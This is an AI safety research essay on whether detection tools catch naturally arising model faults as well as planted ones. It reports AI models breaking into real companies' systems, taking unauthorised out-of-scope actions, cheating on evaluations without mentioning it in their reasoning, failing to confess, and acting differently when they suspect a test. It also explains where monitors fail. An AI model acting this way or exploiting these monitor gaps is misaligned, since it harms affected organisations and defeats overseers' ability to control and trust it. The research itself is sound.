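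Results were similar for Pando, an older suite of small models that follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with DPO, each on the rule it already followed. The originals had kept only 85.7 percent of the base model's chat score, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. The logit lens became most useful on the models whose knowledge and chat scores improved most with retraining. But the logit lens was one of nine tools compared, and a correlation doesn't show that repairing a model makes its fault easier to read.

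This kind of damage seems to be common. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from a few weeks of exploratory work, argues for more natural model organisms. Wang and colleagues summarise it as finding that many released model organisms follow instructions less well than their base models and have less coherent preferences. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes a test in which models answer the same question several times, using questions where a contradiction can't be explained by ambiguity or indifference. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but fine-tuned model organisms typically did so often, including on questions about AI safety.

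If a model contradicts itself whenever someone repeats a question, its behaviour rate may not measure a stable tendency. A 50 percent rate could come from a model that reliably misbehaves in half the situations or from one that gives incompatible answers in all of them. An auditor might also notice the contradictions and become suspicious for reasons unrelated to the planted fault. An auditor examining a frontier model with a natural fault would probably not have this clue.

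The damage can be limited. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues ran Arcadia Alignment's tests on the model they had trained to behave differently under monitoring. Its preferences had lost some coherence, but much less than those of earlier model organisms, and its capabilities were almost intact. Most of the loss came from the initial training on documents and transcripts, and reinforcement learning added little.

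### A bias that is rarer but easier to find

Wang and colleagues' clinical models went through a full audit. They trained 603 candidates to give biased answers to medical questions and kept the 163 that showed their bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it. Of these, 61 chose a low dose for Asian patients, 59 diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in women, and 43 chose aggressive treatment for young patients.

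The auditing agent started with ten of a model's answers, three of them to questions with the trigger, and the information that the model answered medical questions and might be biased. It could then question the model for up to 15 turns, and another model graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues chose the starting answers so that the answers to questions with the trigger were no less accurate than the rest. Otherwise, the agent could have found the bias just by looking at what the wrong answers had in common.

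The agent identified the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. This order doesn't follow the behaviour rates. In one set of DPO training runs, models with the gender bias gave the biased answer 86 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for models with the race bias. The difference is larger when measured against the untrained model, which already chose the low dose for Asian patients in 26 percent of cases but diagnosed arthritis in women in only 4 percent. Training therefore raised the gender bias by about 81 percentage points and the race bias by about 39.

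The most likely reason is that some models' answers reveal more of their reasoning than others', since the agent did much better with models that put their bias into words. One model with the race bias generated an explanation that genetic differences might affect how a patient from Asia metabolises a drug. An answer like this gives an auditor far more evidence than one that selects the lowest dose without explanation. The training data contained only the answers, so the models were not trained to produce these explanations.

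The agent's effort makes the three biases harder to compare. When it could only chat with the models, it used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns, and it tried hardest on the age bias, where it did worst. A more persistent agent might have found all three biases about equally well, or it might have pursued more false leads.

Steering, the J-lens and a sparse autoencoder all improved the agent's grades on the models with the race bias, but steering lowered the agent's average grade by 0.21 on those with the age bias. In one of the age-bias audits with steering, the agent saw a steered answer containing an invented prescription for lithium, suspected that the model favoured lithium for bipolar disorder, and never tested whether the patient's age mattered. A detection limit for the agent with steering would therefore depend on which bias the researchers had planted, even if all the models misbehaved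 equally often.

General quality did not predict detectability consistently either. The J-lens correlations for the race and gender biases are opposite, but they involve different measures of quality (medical accuracy and chat quality), so they don't contradict each other. They still make it hard to state a general rule that healthier models are easier to read, which the logit lens results might have suggested. The models also only had to exceed a minimum behaviour rate, not match one another, so differences in rate within each bias could explain some of these correlations.

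### What a matched rate controls for

Behaviour rate does determine detectability for one simple kind of audit. Suppose an auditor collects $n$ independent answers to the same sort of prompts that the researchers used to measure the rate $r$, and recognises each bad answer with probability $c$. The chance of catching the fault is

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - (1 - rc)^n$$

If two models have the same $r$ and the auditor always recognises misbehaviour, so that $c = 1$, the auditor is equally likely to catch either of them, however the fault arose. An automated check for programs that hardcode their expected answers comes close to this perfect recognition.

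When an auditor can fail to recognise a bad answer, two models that misbehave equally often may not be equally easy to detect. Suppose two models each misbehave 70 percent of the time. The first explains its bias openly, and the auditor recognises 90 percent of its bad answers. The second gives bad answers that look like reasonable judgement calls, and the auditor recognises only 2 percent of them. After ten answers, the auditor has almost certainly caught the first model but has only a 13 percent chance of having caught the second. Researchers could in principle match models on $rc$, the misbehaviour rate times the chance of recognition, instead of on $r$ alone. But $c$ depends on the auditor as well as the model, so the scale would no longer measure only the fault.

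For a tool that reads activations on unrelated text, $r$ doesn't appear in the calculation. The model isn't misbehaving while the tool examines it, so the tool can only detect traces left by training. Two models with the same behaviour rate can have very different traces, as the integrated models and the students show, so matching the rate doesn't make them interchangeable. Szablewski and colleagues still have good reason to recommend matching as a minimum standard, because it rules out the objection that one fault was easier to read just because the model showed it more often.

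Rates are also harder to compare when one of the faults is natural, because the two rates may come from different kinds of prompts. Researchers know what triggers a planted fault, so they measure the fault's rate on prompts that contain the trigger. For a natural fault, they may only have a rate on ordinary prompts. A natural fault that appears in 1 percent of ordinary answers might appear in 70 percent of answers under some condition that nobody has discovered. An auditor who matches it with an implant that misbehaves on 1 percent of its trigger prompts is comparing the natural fault's rate on ordinary prompts with the implant's rate on triggered ones.

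The existing tests also mostly concern models that misbehave often. Kane and colleagues required a rate above 50 percent, and Wang and colleagues required at least 60 or 75 percent, depending on the bias. A dangerous natural fault could be much rarer, and matching two models closely takes many more answers at low rates. Measuring a rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 43 answers if the rate is 70 percent and about 9,900 if it is 1 percent. Blending a planted model's weights back towards the original's might produce models with a range of lower rates using little computation, but researchers would still have to score enough answers from each one to measure its rate.

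## What happens when detectors are used on misbehaviour that nobody planted?

Comparing recipes tests only half of the third condition, because researchers planted every fault in those experiments. Testing the other half requires running a detector on misbehaviour that nobody planted and checking the results against independent evidence. Reward hacking comes closest to allowing this, because a model that exploits a known loophole leaves the evidence in its answer.

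### Cheating that a model picks up in training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in three environments they built with known loopholes. In the first, the model solves programming problems but can also redefine the function that runs the tests. In the second, it answers medical questions and earns partial reward for agreeing with a patient's incorrect self-diagnosis. In the third, it writes short biographies and can raise its score by adding false claims. Nobody prompted or fine-tuned the model to cheat beforehand. But the researchers chose the loopholes, and a loophole that nobody knows about could lead to a different kind of cheating.

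In the coding environment, the researchers tested two detectors, an activation probe trained on other datasets and a much larger language model that judged the answers. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5 percent false positive rate on validation data, then penalised flagged answers during training. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, and most runs still ended in reward hacking.

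Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so that the detectors were right 90, 70 or 50 percent of the time. The 90 and 70 percent versions did as well as or better than real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training. A real detector's errors follow a pattern, and training against it favours the cheating it misses.

A detection rate can be correct for the examples used to measure it and still be badly wrong later. Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of crude cheats and 20 percent of subtle ones. On a test set that is nine-tenths crude, it catches 87.5 percent. If training removes most of the crude cheats and leaves a mixture that is nine-tenths subtle, the same probe catches 27.5 percent. The effect should be weaker for a detector that developers use only after training. But developers also fix cheating that they notice in other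 ways, so the natural faults that survive until an audit are probably harder to notice than a random sample of natural faults would be.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes probes for the stage before a model's cheating is obvious. They track whether the model judges a solution to be correct, whether it predicts that a flawed check will accept the solution, and whether it reasons about exploiting the difference. The model assesses the same solutions at every checkpoint, and the probes score the model's activations just before it answers, much as the sleeper-agent probes do. Keeping the solutions fixed prevents the probes from just recognising whichever exploit the model produces at that stage of training. But the probes' labels come from the model's own answers to structured questions, so any errors in those answers carry over into the labels.

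*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studies reward hacking produced by fine-tuning on examples of it, so the experiment is less natural than the title suggests. The monitor is trained on a clean model and a fully reward-hacking one, then tested on models whose fine-tuning data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent reward-hacking examples. This tests whether the monitor works at proportions it was not trained on, but not whether it works on misbehaviour that arises in another way.

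### Lies outside the probe's training data

Researchers usually train deception probes on lies they have asked a model to tell. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instructed to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-play. They tested the probes in more realistic scenarios, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The AUROC for separating deceptive from honest responses was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses.

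These are good results, and nobody had fine-tuned the model to deceive in these scenarios. But the researchers chose scenarios they expected to produce deception. The 1 percent false-positive rate also comes from chats unrelated to deception, and an honest model suspected of insider trading might set off the probe more often than one suggesting a recipe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

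*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of lies from four open models. Existing detection techniques systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone did not show whether the model had lied. Those are the cases where an auditor would most want a tool that reads activations.

### Monitors and interpretability tools on real incidents

In 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Nobody had trained the models to gain such access, and logs recorded their actions. Anthropic's pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

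Anthropic's search for such incidents also tested its ability to detect them. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million (about 2 percent) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody would know about a case that both searches missed.

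Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that ship with one of its public models would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. The classifiers exist to block hacking, which these exercises require, so evaluators switch them off. If left on, they would presumably have blocked much of the permitted work as well, which makes the first result less impressive.

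A third kind of monitor reads a model's written reasoning after the fact and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have caught two incidents but missed the most serious one, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true.

Anthropic used two interpretability tools to look for what the written reasoning might not show. *Natural language autoencoders* turn activations into a paragraph of explanation. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. For Mythos 5, the results were weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. Anthropic cautions that the autoencoders can produce made-up explanations and that the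 template lens only scores single words, so it gives weight to their results mainly when they agree. Overall, it trusts the written reasoning and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than either tool.

The tools therefore helped explain a case that was already visible in the logs. Finding an unknown case among millions of harmless transcripts is harder, and an auditor trying to do that would need to know how often the tools report a similar mismatch when nothing is wrong.

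A monitor's errors can be estimated better when the misbehaviour is more common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a language model as a monitor to look for cheating in its security evaluations. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and estimated how often it missed cheating that people had identified. The Decoder reports that cheating rates across the five models ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs).

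AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. Whether they are depends on both kinds of error. If a model cheats in a share $p$ of runs, and the monitor flags a share $c$ of those and a share $f$ of the honest ones, the flagged share is

$$d = pc + (1-p)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{d-f}{c-f}$$

With $d$ at 14.1 percent, if the monitor catches 80 percent of cheating and flags 1 percent of honest runs, the true rate is 16.6 percent. If it catches only half of cheating and still flags 1 percent of honest runs, the true rate is 26.7 percent. But if it catches 80 percent of cheating and flags 5 percent of honest runs, the true rate is 12.1 percent, which is below the measured rate. The revisions to reduce false positives make AISI's reading reasonable. The correction also assumes that the monitor catches other cheating as often as it caught the hand-identified examples, which people had managed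 to notice.

### Rates in a scenario

Researchers report all of these natural failures as rates in particular scenarios, such as cheating per security evaluation or harmful actions per simulated exercise. They don't report them as poison rates or numbers of training steps, so behaviour rate is the only one of the earlier scales on which they already place natural faults. The ranking of the same two models can reverse on that scale.

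In September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, in simulations where it could take actions the task did not authorise. The model's security safeguards were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed the out-of-scope action AISI was looking for in 29.2 percent of runs. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The order was reversed in OpenAI's own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope.

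| Scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI simulation: completed an out-of-scope action | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI test: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI simulation of internal coding work: flags for more serious misbehaviour | About twice Astra's number | About half Sol's number |

The last row comes from OpenAI's system card for Astra and covers more than 54,000 tasks. An auditor who wanted to plant a fault as strong as Sol's natural one could train a model to misbehave in either 6.3 percent or 48 percent of runs, and each rate would match one of the scenarios.

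The reversal has several possible explanations. OpenAI designed its test after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of an internal security evaluation and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, as saying that when specific misbehaviours fall from a high rate to almost zero, it looks like "whack-a-mole", with developers covering up particular problems and leaving the underlying drive in place. If he is right, a low rate on a familiar test is weak evidence about behaviour on an unfamiliar one. The figures fit his explanation, but they would also fit a model that had really improved but found AISI's scenario unusually confusing.

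Some features of AISI's scenario could have confused Astra. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed the action.

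The rate of completed actions also depends on skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model can score higher on this scale without being more inclined to misbehave. If Sol and Astra had each attempted the action in 40 percent of runs, success rates of 16 percent for Sol and 73 percent for Astra would have produced AISI's two figures. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI also saw Astra engage in a range of other unauthorised activity more often than the older models.

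Some faults have never been observed. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, four frontier models worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. AISI found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to do the work. In a 2026 update, AISI describes a new test that places the model partway through a sabotage attempt, with the earlier reasoning and actions supplied, and records what it does next. This test can produce a measurable rate where the first gives zero, but that rate is the probability of continuing sabotage, which an auditor can't convert into the probability of starting it.

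### How unrealistic tests shift the rate

AISI thinks the main limitation of its Astra results is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave better than it otherwise would, but it may also do things that it would not do to real people.

In Anthropic's follow-up experiments, which simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30 percent implies for real systems. However, Mythos 5 had also written that its environment was simulated when it was not, so a model that acts harmfully only after stating this could still do so in a real system.

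Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 percent of the situations it classifies as simulated and 2 percent of those it classifies as real. If it classifies 70 percent of test runs as simulated, the measured misbehaviour rate is 28.6 percent. In real use, where it classifies only 5 percent of situations as simulated, the rate is 3.9 percent. For a model that behaves well only when it classifies a situation as simulated, the test would underestimate the rate instead. The auditor needs to know which kind of model it is before deciding whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

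More realistic tests would reduce both errors. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They showed a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The judge chose ordinary automated audits only 4.6 percent of the time. When the auditing agent could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, this rose to 32.8 percent.

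The tests gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a programming task it could not complete honestly. Its rate of reward hacking did not change significantly as the tests became more realistic. With an older model, Sonnet 3.7, the rate rose slightly, but the uncertainty was large. This suggests that some natural failure rates are fairly stable across levels of realism. However, the judge could still identify most of the improved audits, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when almost certain the situation is real.

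In higher-stakes tests, the temptation itself can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Kissane and colleagues tried a scenario where a model learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Using real system prompts and codebases left the realism score near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0 percent, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3 percent. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (2025) similarly reports that models could not reliably distinguish real coding tasks from the same tasks in AISI's simulated environment, but could still recognise alignment tests from what the task asked them to do.

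An auditor can't remove that clue without removing the opportunity to misbehave. The clue may matter less than it seems, because real emergencies can also look like tests. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge the harmful ones least realistic. A model that mistakes real danger for a test would behave in real use as it does in tests, which may have happened with Mythos 5.

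### Why natural faults might be harder to find

One argument is that ordinary training spreads a fault thinly. Cloud and Slocum suspect that narrow training makes implants unnaturally salient, and the integrated models that Szablewski and colleagues trained were usually among the hardest to read. Mythos 5's biased reasoning provides some evidence from a natural fault. When Anthropic searched its training data for the origin, it found examples of such reasoning in reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it found no single root cause. A fault with scattered causes could still have a concentrated representation inside the model, and nobody has ruled this out. But the tools that did best on implants relied on traces of a uniform dataset, and there was no such dataset in Mythos 5's case.

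A fault can also be hard to separate from a useful skill. AISI's security evaluations require a model to break into systems, persist after failures and look for unexpected routes. Cheating means doing the same things to the wrong system. A probe for "hacking" would therefore go off in honest runs too, whereas many implants, such as a love of Italian food or a repeated hateful phrase, have no counterpart in the model's legitimate work. This mainly affects tools that read activations, because a monitor with a full record of actions can check which system the model touched.

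The third argument concerns concealment. AISI expects that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, or put more effort into hiding them. The builders of one testbed of models that behave well only when watched point out that they can confirm a planted fault only by catching the model misbehaving, so the models they can use are by design easier to catch than the ones they worry about. They concluded that their models were too simple for the results to transfer to powerful systems, or even to the best current ones. They still think a much larger and more varied collection would be useful, just as a drug trial with thousands of different patients is more convincing than one with a single closely matched patient.

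Researchers have found little deliberate concealment so far. AISI found no clear increase in attempted cheating with model capability, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence of its actions in the four incidents. This counts against the view that capable models already conceal most of what they do wrong. The evidence is limited, however, because AISI and Anthropic would both have missed any case that a model successfully concealed.

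### Why they might be easier

A natural fault may appear in many more places than an implant with a single trigger. Wong and colleagues cite earlier findings that models which learn simple reward hacks can go on to more complex ones and sometimes become misaligned more broadly. All five models in AISI's cheating study cheated, often by several methods, so an auditor who misses one kind of cheating has a good chance of seeing another. This helps only if the test creates conditions in which the model misbehaves. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use. The worst misbehaviour appeared in an exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, a kind of exercise Anthropic had never tested.

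Written reasoning is another cause for optimism. Many implants are reactions learned from examples, without any reasoning, but a model that works out how to cheat may write the plan down. Anthropic was able to follow Mythos 5's decisions through more than 1,800 actions by reading its reasoning. AISI's findings are less encouraging, because the models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, chooses how much to reason before each action and rarely wrote anything before the action that counted as cheating. Even with the reasoning, an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion, as the monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident did.

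The third argument concerns confession. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their implanted models not to confess. Developers don't normally do this, so a naturally misaligned model might admit its fault when asked. In Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model was willing to acknowledge its biased reasoning under questioning, but Mythos 5 was not. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 percent of its answers, or 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. In AISI's study, models did not consistently admit cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Auditors therefore can't rely on a model to confess, even if it hasn't been trained not to.

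Whether natural faults are harder to detect than planted ones probably depends on the tool. I expect them to be mostly harder for tools that read activations, because the planted traces that helped those tools are weak or absent in the closest imitations of ordinary training. For audits that observe behaviour, the evidence doesn't settle which kind is harder. Natural cheating is common and often blatant, but the most serious known case got past Anthropic's pre-release audit.

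### Who decides that a model was deceptive?

Comparing planted and natural faults directly requires correctly labelled natural cases. It is feasible to get these for cheating that exploits a known loophole, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack such cases of deception. Labelling a statement deceptive requires a claim about what the model believes and intends, since a false statement can also come from confusion or from playing a role. Smith et al. consider several proposed workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

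Anthropic's incidents show how hard it can be to work out why models misbehaved, even with complete transcripts and the ability to rerun them. In July 2026, the company reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that claim as too strong, since the claim had relied on what the models wrote.

Later experiments make it less likely that Mythos 5 simply made a mistake. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement only about 1 percent of the time. Stronger evidence that the environment was real did not change its behaviour much until the evidence was unambiguous. Yet Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly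 aware of being misleading, and described its behaviour as "biased reasoning". People can also talk themselves into convenient beliefs, and it is not obvious whether a deception detector should go off when they state them.

Even the simpler label "out of scope" can be disputed. In another AISI exercise, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI also gave the agents live internet access to download tools, but according to OpenAI's account of the incident, nobody told them explicitly how they could and could not use it. AISI thinks this may have contributed to the incident. A strict labeller would count every unauthorised action in such a run as misbehaviour, including some that a lenient one would treat as misunderstandings, so the model's failure rate would depend on who did the labelling.

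Wrong labels can make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose a test set contains 100 false statements labelled as deceptive, but 20 of them are honest mistakes. A perfect deception detector would flag 80 and appear to miss a fifth of the cases, while a tool that only recognises false statements would flag all 100. With an implant, researchers at least know what they trained the model to do, which is a large part of why they still test on implants.
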